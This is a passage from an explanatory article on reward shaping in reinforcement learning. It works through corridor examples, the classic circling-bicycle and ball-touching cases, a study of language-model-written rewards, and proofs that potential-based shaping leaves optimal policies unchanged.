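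These bounds show how the effort grows, but they are of little use for predicting how much a given problem will take. One factor in Nanda and Chen's bound is λ^−(4r + 2), where λ is ε divided by the number of actions and r is roughly the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With ε = 0.1, two actions and r = 3, that factor alone is more than 10¹⁸. Their analysis also excludes plain ε-greedy exploration, because its action probabilities change abruptly when the order of two Q-values switches, and they knew of no finite-time analysis of it. For SARSA, they note that existing finite-time results require the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the Q-table. Such a policy cannot become nearly greedy, so those results do not guarantee convergence to the optimal values.

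A learner also loses reward, compared with an optimal policy, while it is still learning. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning* shows that, with the same exploration rule, the total loss over N steps grows no faster than about N^0.9. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero, but if the loss were as large as the bound allows, halving the average would take about a thousand times as many steps.

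Convergence proofs in this field are long, and some published ones have turned out to be wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) mentions a paper on a related algorithm whose erratum withdrew a main result, and a textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to write the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges when it learns from a continuous run of experience.

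The theorem covers a fixed exploration policy and step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν, where t counts all steps so far and ν lies between 2/3 and 1. It also assumes the reward is a fixed function of the state and the action. The corridor bonus qualifies because the action determines the next state. In the slippery corridor, the bonus depends on where the learner lands, so that case still relies on the proofs on paper. SARSA and Q-learning with a policy that changes as the table changes also rely on those proofs, and Zhang expects that covering these cases would require major additions to the Lean code.

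## How does an added reward teach the wrong behaviour?

If the best policy for R + F does badly on the task reward R, a learner that converges will learn that policy. The best-known example involves a simulated bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a learner had to learn both to keep a bicycle upright and to ride it to a particular place. Randløv and Alstrøm used SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA in which each update also adjusts the entries for earlier steps, with smaller adjustments for steps further back.

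Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing part of the task. At each time step the learner receives five numbers: the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. These vary continuously, so to use a table the designer has to divide their ranges into boxes and treat each box as one state. The learner has nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a shift of its weight. The reward is −1 for a fall and 0 for every other step. To solve the task, the learner has to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, during which it rides 2.8 km.

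To get the bicycle to the goal as well, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

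With the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm used, SARSA(λ) learned to ride the bicycle in circles. On about half of each circle the bicycle heads towards the goal and earns reward, and on the other half it heads away without penalty. At 2.8 metres per second, the speed of the balancing task, one circle takes between 45 seconds and about two minutes, after which the learner can earn the same reward again.

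A similar story comes from simulated soccer, where a designer might add a reward for touching the ball because a player cannot score without it. In Parr's version (*Shaping*, 2024), the player "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. To see why, suppose that a goal earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, a touch earns 1, and the player can touch the ball on every second step. With γ = 0.99, endless touching is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 50, about five times as much as a goal.

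Parr names no source for the story. It probably comes from the team for the RoboCup soccer simulator that Andre and Teller describe in *Evolving Team Darwin United*. They built the team with genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by selection and needs no Q-table, so the story is at most an anecdote about a different kind of learner. The arithmetic still applies to any method that maximises the same discounted reward.

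*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that do not come from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

### When going back and forth beats the goal

The corridor shows how large a bonus has to be to cause this. Suppose the designer adds a reward of c to every step right, including the step into G, and nothing to a step left.

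In state 3, the learner can finish at once and receive 10 + c. It can also go left, come back and then finish. The round trip earns one extra bonus on its second step, worth γc, but delays finishing by two steps, which lowers the value of finishing from 10 + c to γ²(10 + c). The trip is therefore worth making if

γc > (1 − γ²)(10 + c).

With γ = 0.9 this becomes 0.9c > 0.19 × (10 + c), which holds if c is greater than 1.9/0.71, or about 2.68. After the trip the learner faces the same choice in state 3, so if one round trip is worth making, the next one is too, and the learner never finishes.

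With c = 2, the optimal Q-values in state 3 are 12 for right and 11.52 for left. With c = 3, they are 13 for right and 14.21 for left, so the best action there changes to left. Right remains the best action in states 1 and 2. But the task return from state 1 drops from 8.1 to 0, because the learner now turns round just before the goal every time.

Solving the inequality for c gives the general threshold:

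c > 10(1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1)

| Discount factor | Loss from delaying the finish by two steps | Threshold for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.68 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.99% | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

A learner with a discount factor close to 1 is easier to mislead because delay reduces the value of reaching the goal very little. At γ = 0.99, putting off the goal for another round trip loses only 2% of the value of finishing, so even a small bonus makes up for it. If γ is below about 0.618, no bonus of this kind is large enough to mislead the learner, because the step into G gives c immediately, and that is worth more than all the later, discounted bonuses from going back and forth.

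In the earlier example, the bonus of 1 for only the step from state 2 to state 3 was harmless at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, a round trip gains 0.99 in bonus and loses 0.2 through delay, so the same bonus keeps the learner from reaching the goal.

Lowering the discount factor γ is not much of a remedy, because long tasks need a high one. In a corridor with 20 cells before the goal, the reward of 10 at the goal has a discounted value of only 1.35 from the far end at γ = 0.9, but 8.26 at γ = 0.99. Designers also have the most reason to add a bonus in long tasks.

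Even a bonus below the threshold can delay the learner. Suppose c is 2, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5, and the learner has gone back and forth between states 2 and 3 for so long that Q(3, left) is close to 9.47. The first arrival at G raises Q(3, right) from 0 to 6, the second to 9 and the third to 10.5. Until the third arrival, left is the greedy action in state 3, and the learner reaches G only when it picks right at random.

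Without discounting, a larger reward for the goal does not stop the agent from going back and forth to collect the added reward. Klassen gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Enough round trips will outweigh a goal reward of any size.

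The bicycle task had no penalty for riding away from the goal. In the corridor, a penalty of c for each step left removes the problem. A round trip from state 3 then incurs a penalty of c for the step left and receives a bonus worth only γc for the step back, so the added rewards never make the trip worthwhile, however large c is. Potential-based shaping applies the same kind of offsetting to every possible path.

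### A bonus for every step

A bonus can do harm even when it favours no direction. Suppose the designer adds a bonus b to every step, whatever the learner does. A learner that never finishes receives a discounted total of b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), which is 10b when γ = 0.9. Finishing from state 3 gives 10 + b. Never finishing is therefore better when 10b > 10 + b, which means b must be greater than 10/9, or about 1.11. At γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to about 0.10.

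The threshold is the same in states 1 and 2, because the steps toward G also give b. It is also the same whether the learner avoids G by walking into the wall in state 1 or by going back and forth between any two cells.

In a task that never ends, the same bonus leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, because every policy receives b on every step and so every Q-value rises by b/(1 − γ). But in the corridor, the learner's actions determine how many steps the episode lasts, and so how many bonuses it gets. If the learner stayed in G and kept receiving b, finishing from state 3 at γ = 0.9 would be worth 10 + 10b, and waiting would have no advantage.

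A designer can add such a bonus by accident by adding a constant to every reward. In Randløv's grid worlds, the reward is −0.1 for a step that does not reach the goal and 1 for reaching it, and γ is 0.98. Suppose someone adds 0.2 to every reward to get rid of the negative numbers. The rewards become 0.1 for each step and 1.2 for the goal. Wandering forever now has a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5, which is more than any path to the goal returns, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

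Parr's version of the bicycle story differs from Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, but it is a good example of a bonus for every step. The learner receives the bonus for as long as it stays upright, wherever it rides. These bonuses can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, riding in circles may be the best policy.

### A charge for every step

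A penalty on every step favours policies that end the episode sooner, which is often what the designer wants. Klassen describes a grid world from Ng and colleagues' experiments in which every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. The episode ends only at the goal, so the penalty simply favours shorter routes.

The penalty can make a bad ending attractive if the agent can reach one. Suppose the wall at the left end of the corridor is replaced with a pit, so that going left from state 1 ends the episode with a task reward of 0. Under the task reward alone, walking from state 1 to G is worth 8.1, so the agent should avoid the pit.

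Now charge k for every step, with γ = 0.9. The walk to G takes three steps and costs k + 0.9k + 0.81k = 2.71k, while the pit costs only k. The pit is the better choice if

−k > 8.1 − 2.71k,

which means a k greater than about 4.74. The threshold is high because G is only three steps away. With 20 cells and γ = 0.99, the walk from the far end costs 18.2k, and a charge of 0.5 is enough to send the learner into the pit.

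An added reward could spoil the balancing task even more easily. In that task, a fall gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.99. Suppose a designer added a reward of −0.02 per step, perhaps hoping for a faster ride. Riding forever would then give a return of −0.02/(1 − 0.99) = −2. If a fall ends the episode, falling on the first step would give −1.02, and even a fall after many steps would give more than −2, so the best policy would be to fall off.

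### Three faults that need different repairs

These examples contain three separate faults, and repairing one may leave the others in place.

The bicycle gained extra reward by returning to where it had been. A designer can look for this fault by adding up the extra rewards around each loop. Parr's rule for γ = 1 is that they should add up to zero around every loop.

**A bonus for every step can make the episode end too late, and a penalty for every step can make it end too early.** The bonus also adds reward to every loop, so in the corridor this fault looks the same as the bicycle's. The two can be told apart if reaching G gives a reward of 10 and returns the learner to state 1 instead of ending the episode. A constant bonus of any size is then harmless, but a bonus for the step from state 2 to state 3 can still trap the learner between those two states if it is greater than about 21 (at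 γ = 0.9). A penalty for every step can drive the learner into the pit without any loop being involved.

**A subgoal that outweighs the goal.** Suppose there is no charge, but the designer pays a one-time bonus m for entering the pit, perhaps because it contains something useful. The pit is then better than G from state 1 if m is greater than 8.1, from state 2 if m is greater than 10, and from state 3 if m is greater than 12.35. With m = 9, a learner that starts in state 1 goes for the pit, and one that starts in state 2 or 3 goes for G. Removing loops and per-step payments would not help, because this bonus involves neither.

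The subgoal does less damage if the learner can still reach the goal afterwards. With the wall back in place, the learner receives a bonus m the first time it enters state 1, and the state records whether it has already received the bonus. From state 2, collecting the bonus and then going to G is worth m + 7.29, while going straight to G is worth 9. If m is greater than 1.71, the action gap in state 2, the learner makes the detour and still reaches the goal, but later.

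One reward can have more than one fault. The player receives a reward every time it touches the ball, and these rewards add up to more than the reward for a goal. Rewarding only one touch per episode would remove the loop, but if the reward for that touch were larger than the reward for scoring, the player might still risk its chance of a goal to get it.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward, and the same faults appear. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short program from a task description to compute the reward for each step. They tested these rewards on nine tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and on four simulated robot tasks. Their learners used PPO, an algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions instead of keeping a Q-table.

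In DoorKey-8×8, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated programs added a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles, collected a lot of reward and completed the task only about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step adds up to 2 over a long episode, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Circling yields somewhat less than 2 because some of the steps are turns, which don't receive the added reward.

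Another program for the same task gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.01/0.01 = 1, four times the reward for opening the door. After a short training run with this program, the learner succeeded 29% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding. The other common fault in their sample was misunderstanding the task's interface, such as treating the command to turn left as a step to the left. Bonuses too small to guide the learner were rarer.

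The table shows average success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, with ten runs per entry. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5. For the "revised" column, it could rewrite its program up to three times after receiving the results of short training runs.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first version | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
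| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the other three MiniGrid tasks, none of the rewards led to a success rate above 8%. In DoorKey-5×5, LavaGap and FourRooms, the model's first version of the reward did worse than no added reward, and in FourRooms the reward written by hand did too. A low success rate does not prove that the added reward changed the best policy, because the reward may only have slowed learning. The circling learner is clearer evidence of such a change, since it was already collecting a lot of reward while failing at the task.

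Wang and colleagues also checked whether bad luck in training could explain the failures. On DoorKey-8×8, they trained ten PPO learners on one generated reward, and the standard deviation of the success rates was 0.3 percentage points. When they kept the training seed fixed and used ten different generated rewards, it was 47.5 points, so most of the difference between success and failure came from the reward. In a second test, they trained on every combination of five rewards and five seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8 (interval 66% to 100%) and 50% on KeyCorridor (interval 0% to 90%).

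The revisions helped most when the language model received a list of common faults, including a warning against bonuses for every step. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, its revised programs reached 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, although the improvement on DoorKey-8×8 could be due to chance.

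Much of that benefit may be available without revision. Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface from the start, then compared their first and revised versions on the same two tasks. Claude Opus 5 rose from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%, but none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

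The revision process itself had a fault. It warned the language model of reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the task) whenever the learner's average reward was high and its success rate was low. But two of the robot tasks, which reward running or hopping forwards, have no definition of success, so the program recorded every episode of them as a failure. The warning appeared after every short training run on these tasks, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, the revised rewards gave an average return of 525, against 882 for the task's standard reward with the same total number of training episodes.

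## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

In the corridor, charging the learner for every step left stopped it from going back and forth to collect the bonus for steps right. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping prevents this on every path and in every task. The designer first gives each state a potential Φ, usually a higher one for a more promising state. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is then

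F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each step the learner receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

According to the theorem, R + F and R have exactly the same optimal policies. This is true for all transition probabilities and task rewards, so the designer does not need to know them. A poor potential may slow the learner down, but it does not change the optimal policies. The conditions are that γ is below 1, that F uses the same γ as the learner, and that every terminal state has a potential of zero.

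Porteus (1975) reached a similar result much earlier. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, he studied ways to turn a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. His aim was faster calculation rather than learning by trial and error. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits him with the first formal description of reward shaping.

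For the corridor, take potentials of 0, c and 2c in states 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at G. With γ = 0.9 the shaping rewards are:

| Step | Shaping reward | With c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (into the wall) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9c | 2.7 |
| 2 to 1 | −c | −3 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.8c | 2.4 |
| 3 to 2 | −1.1c | −3.3 |
| 3 to G | −2c | −6 |

Walking to G is still the best policy, even though the added reward in the last row subtracts 6 when the learner reaches the goal. With c = 6 it would subtract 12, which is more than the goal's reward of 10. There are two ways to prove that the best policy stays the same.

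### Cancelling terms along a path

Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After N steps the sum is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

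If the path has ended in a terminal state, Φ(s_N) is zero. If the path never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded over a finite set of states. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. F therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the best policy for R is also the best for R + F. This also holds when transitions are random, because the average of −Φ(s₀) over all paths from s₀ is still −Φ(s₀).

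*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the route.

In the corridor, a learner that starts in state 2 and walks to the goal collects

0.8c + 0.9 × (−2c) = −c.

A learner that goes back and forth between states 2 and 3 collects a shaping reward of 0.8c − 0.9 × 1.1c = −0.19c on its first round trip. Each later trip is worth 0.81 times the one before, so the total is −0.19c/(1 − 0.81) = −c. The walk collects the same total shaping reward and also earns the task's reward of 10.

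### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

The second proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, starts from the Bellman equation for the task reward:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again, which changes nothing. The result is

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

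The potential Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. So this is the Bellman equation for R + F, and the table Q∗ − Φ solves it. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q∗ − Φ contains the optimal Q-values for the shaped reward.

All the Q-values in one state fall by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order cannot change. With c = 3 the corridor's Q-values become:

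| State | Potential | Left, R | Right, R | Left, R + F | Right, R + F | Action gap, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.29 | 9 | 4.29 | 6 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.1 | 10 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |

In the earlier example, left became the best action in state 3 when every step right earned a plain bonus of 3. Here the potential also rises by 3 from one cell to the next, but every action gap stays the same size.

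The proof requires Φ to be zero at terminal states. The Q-values there are zero with or without shaping, so they can equal Q∗ − Φ only if Φ is zero.

### Every policy shifts by the same amount

The same shift applies to the Q-values of any policy. Suppose shaping lowers the value of the next state s′ by Φ(s′). The learner loses γΦ(s′) through that lower value but receives γΦ(s′) as part of F. These cancel, leaving only −Φ(s), so the value of the present state is lower by Φ(s). For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Reward Shaping* applies this argument backwards from the last step to the first.

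If shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the difference between any two policies is the same under both rewards. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the task, which matters because training usually stops before the policy is perfect. For example, a learner in state 3 that follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 occasionally steps left, which reduces its expected return from 10 to about 9.9. Under the shaped reward, with the potentials above and c = 3, those steps reduce the return from 4 to about 3.9, which is the same loss.

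Shaping leaves the absolute loss unchanged but raises it as a share of the best possible return, from 1% to about 2.6%. A designer who stops training at "97% of the optimum" would therefore apply a different standard after shaping.

A uniform shift also suggests that shaping does little more than change the Q-table's initial values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved this.

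### What a loop earns

The theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its total by looping. Single steps of a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, as the step from state 2 to state 3 does every time the learner takes it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward.

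Even around a loop, the extra rewards usually don't sum to zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives their sum as (γ^L − 1)Φ(s) for a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s. Parr's rule that the extra rewards should cancel around every loop is the special case γ = 1. With discounting, the sum has the opposite sign to Φ(s).

Negative potentials are common, because designers often use minus the distance to the goal. In the corridor this gives −3, −2 and −1, with 0 at G. A learner that walks into the wall in state 1 then receives

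0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3

each time, for doing nothing useful. If it does so forever, it collects 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. But the three steps of the walk to G pay 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and their discounted sum is also 3.

Multiplying the potential by ten changes none of this. The learner then receives 3 for every bump into the wall. A plain bonus above 1.11 for every step was enough to keep the learner from finishing, but the 3 is harmless here because the steps towards G give rewards of 12, 11 and 10.

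In a task that never ends, a constant bonus of b on every step is also potential-based, with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state, which is why it did not change the ranking of actions. In the corridor, G must have a potential of zero, so the bonus on the final step would have to be b/(1 − γ), or 10b when γ = 0.9. The constant bonus adds only b there, and the missing 9b made finishing unattractive.

The BattleCity rule is not potential-based either, because it adds 4e at every step based on the current distance to the enemy tank. A potential-based reward would be based on the discounted change in that distance.

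Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained neural networks with PPO on small grid worlds where they added a bonus whenever the potential rose but made no deduction when it fell. An agent could then collect about 2 in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

### Why no other form is always safe

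Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, adding F makes a policy optimal that is not optimal for the task. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only additive form guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged for every task.

The idea behind the converse is that if F is not potential-based, two paths from the same state can collect different amounts of shaping reward. In a task where the learner can take either path, the task reward can favour the path with less shaping reward, but by slightly less than the difference in shaping reward. Adding F then gives the worse path the higher total reward.

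The corridor bonus of 1 for the step from state 2 to state 3 is an example. From state 2, walking to the goal collects the bonus once. Going back and forth collects it on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. With a goal reward of 10, the walk is worth 1 + 9 = 10, so it is much better than going back and forth. With the same bonus and layout but a goal reward of only 4, the walk would be worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, and the learner would never finish.

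A bonus that changes the best policy in one task may leave it unchanged in another, so the converse does not imply that every other bonus is harmful. A designer who knows the task may be able to show that a particular bonus is safe there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

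Whether an added reward is harmless can depend on exact probabilities. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a shaping reward is harmless if it has the same average for every state and action. In the slippery corridor, where going right from state 2 succeeds 80% of the time, suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for a success and −4 for a failure, which averages 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If the floor becomes less slippery and 90% of attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the added reward becomes a bonus for going right from state 2.

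The original converse assumes that, as far as the designer knows, any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers know more than this. In a grid world, they know at least that the learner cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one. The original converse leaves open whether, given such knowledge, other forms of added reward would also leave the best policy unchanged.

Jenner and colleagues closed most of this gap. They start from a map of which steps are possible and require only that it has "distinguishing actions", meaning that for any two possible next states of a state, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. Potential-based shaping is then still the only form that is safe for every task reward and all transition probabilities that fit the map. They assume that γ is below 1 and that rewards are bounded, and they treat a terminal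 state as one the learner never leaves.

The corridor meets their condition even if the designer knows exactly where each action leads, since left and right always lead to different cells. Only the task reward can then vary, and varying it was enough to make the bonus of 1 change the best policy.

### Terminal states need a potential of zero

A designer who computes the potential from a formula, such as the number of subgoals reached, will often give terminal states a nonzero potential. The first proof then fails, because the discounted sum of the added rewards along a path is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the first term now depends on where the episode ends. In the middle of an episode, the potential added when the learner enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. The learner never leaves a terminal state, so the potential added on entering it is never subtracted.

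Suppose a learner can choose between two exits, each one step away. The first pays 10 and the second pays 8, so the first is better. The designer gives the second exit a potential of 5 and the first a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are

10 + 0.9 × 0 − Φ(s) = 10 − Φ(s) for the first exit and

8 + 0.9 × 5 − Φ(s) = 12.5 − Φ(s) for the second.

The learner now chooses the worse exit. Any potential above 2/0.9, or about 2.22, would have this effect. In Grześ's own example, the exits give rewards of 0 and 100 and have potentials of 1,000 and 10, respectively. The learner chooses the exit with reward 0 whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

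The right condition took some time to find. Grześ recounts that the 1999 theorem ruled out shaping rewards only for steps that start in a goal state, where the learner takes no steps. Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the step into the goal. This also fails, because the sum then stops one step earlier, at γ^(N − 1) Φ(s_(N − 1)) − Φ(s₀), and a high potential in the last state before an exit can attract the learner to that exit. Setting the potential of the terminal state to zero removes the leftover term.

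With discounting, giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential C can still change the best policy, because it adds γ^N C to the return, and this term depends on the episode's length N. A positive C rewards finishing early, and a negative C rewards delay. If G had a potential of −12, finishing from state 3 would be worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8 and never finishing would be worth 0, before subtracting Φ(3) from both. The learner would therefore avoid the goal.

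When potentials are negative, the correct rule gives a positive shaping reward, −Φ(s), for a step into any terminal state, good or bad. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the effect in a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the two choices give equal shaping reward, because a learner that continues to the goal receives the rest on later steps. Stepping into lava is therefore never the best choice under R + F, although its immediate reward is higher.

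### The discount factor in F must match the learner's

The simpler formula F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) rewards progress and is correct when the learner does not discount future rewards. With discounting, the terms along a path no longer cancel, and Devlin and Kudenko (2011) state in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that F must use the learner's own discount factor.

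With the corridor potentials 0, c, 2c and 0, the simpler formula pays c for the step from state 2 to state 3, −c for the step back, and −2c for the step into G. From state 2, a learner with γ = 0.9 can choose between two plans:

- Walking to G is worth 9 + c − 0.9 × 2c = 9 − 0.8c.
- Going back and forth forever is worth c − 0.9c + 0.81c − … = c/1.9, or about 0.53c.

Going back and forth is better if c is greater than 9/1.326, or about 6.8. At c = 7, the walk is worth 3.4 and the loop is worth 3.68. With the correct formula, no value of c could make the loop better.

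One can see what went wrong by splitting the simpler formula in two:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The rest is an extra reward for being in a state with a high potential, which the learner receives again on every visit. In the corridor, this extra reward is 0.1 × 2c = 0.2c for each arrival in state 3, 0.1c for each arrival in state 2, and zero for reaching G.

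With γ = 0.99, the extra reward per step is only 1% of the potential, but it adds up over many more steps. The same calculation as before gives a threshold of about 6.7 for c, so a discount factor close to 1 hardly makes the mistake safer. The sign of the potential matters more. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the extra reward penalises each step that ends away from the goal, so in the corridor it favours walking directly there. In a task with a pit, the same penalty could lead the learner to enter the pit.

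Rewards generated by a language model can also have this fault. Wang and colleagues did not require the model's programs to include the discount factor, and some programs also penalised the learner for lack of progress. The researchers therefore do not claim that these rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, even though many of the programs reward progress in some form.

### Time limits, undiscounted tasks and hidden state

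Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. The learner may then be in a state with a nonzero potential, which makes the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) nonzero too. In the corridor, suppose an episode that starts in state 2 stops after ten steps and the learner treats this as a real ending. If it is in state 3 then, the leftover term is 0.9¹⁰ × 2c, or about 0.7c. When c exceeds about 12.9, this is more than the 9 it would get by walking to the goal.

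Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero for whichever state an episode stops in, even if that state keeps its usual potential in the middle of other episodes. This suits a learner that gives the last state a value of zero. Other learners, when an episode is cut off, use the last state's Q-values in the final update, as if the episode had continued. For them the usual potential is correct, because those Q-values include the later shaping rewards that would cancel it.

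Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential and calculate how much the leftover could matter. Their episodes stop after 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so the leftover is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04, times the largest absolute potential. The difference in return between two policies changes by at most twice that amount. With γ = 0.999, the factor would be about 0.72. An episode that ended back at the start, where the potential is −1, would then have a leftover of about −0.72, which is not small compared with a goal reward of 1.

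Without discounting, the leftover term does not shrink, so the theorem needs another assumption. Klassen requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. The corridor fails this requirement because a learner can go back and forth forever. With γ = 1 and potentials 0, c, 2c and 0, a learner that goes back and forth from state 2 has a shaping total that alternates between c and 0, while one that walks to the goal gets a total of 10 − c. If c is 12, walking to the goal gives −2, which is worse than going back and forth, where the total never drops below 0.

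Grześ shows that if every episode of an undiscounted task ends, all terminal states can share any one potential, because each episode receives it exactly once and at full value. Klassen's repaired version of the earlier undiscounted example has a potential of 9 at its only goal. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so a round trip loses 2 instead of gaining 1.

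The theorem concerns policies that choose actions from the full state, but a learner may see only part of it, as when a robot sees only nearby cells. The first proof still works then, because the terms cancel along every path regardless of how the learner chose its actions. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar explain, shaping therefore lowers the expected return of every policy based on a limited view by the average potential of the starting states, so the comparison between any two such policies stays the same. The designer can compute the potential from a full map that the learner never sees.

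The second proof does not carry over as easily. If states 1 and 2 of the corridor looked identical to the learner, they would share one row of the table, and no single number could be the potential of both. Shaping still leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged, but the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer guarantees that the learner finds the best policy, with or without shaping.

Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria when several learners share a task. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no learner can gain by changing only its own policy. The learners may still settle on a different equilibrium than they would without shaping.

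## When does shaping speed up learning?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the reason to use it is to speed up learning, which it does not always do. When Q-values are stored in a table, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting from different Q-values, and bad starting values can add more learning time than good ones save.

### The same updates from a different start

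Wiewiora compares two Q-learners that go through the same steps. The shaped learner receives R + F, while the unshaped learner receives only R but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) for each state s. Wiewiora proves by induction that this difference never changes as the two learn.

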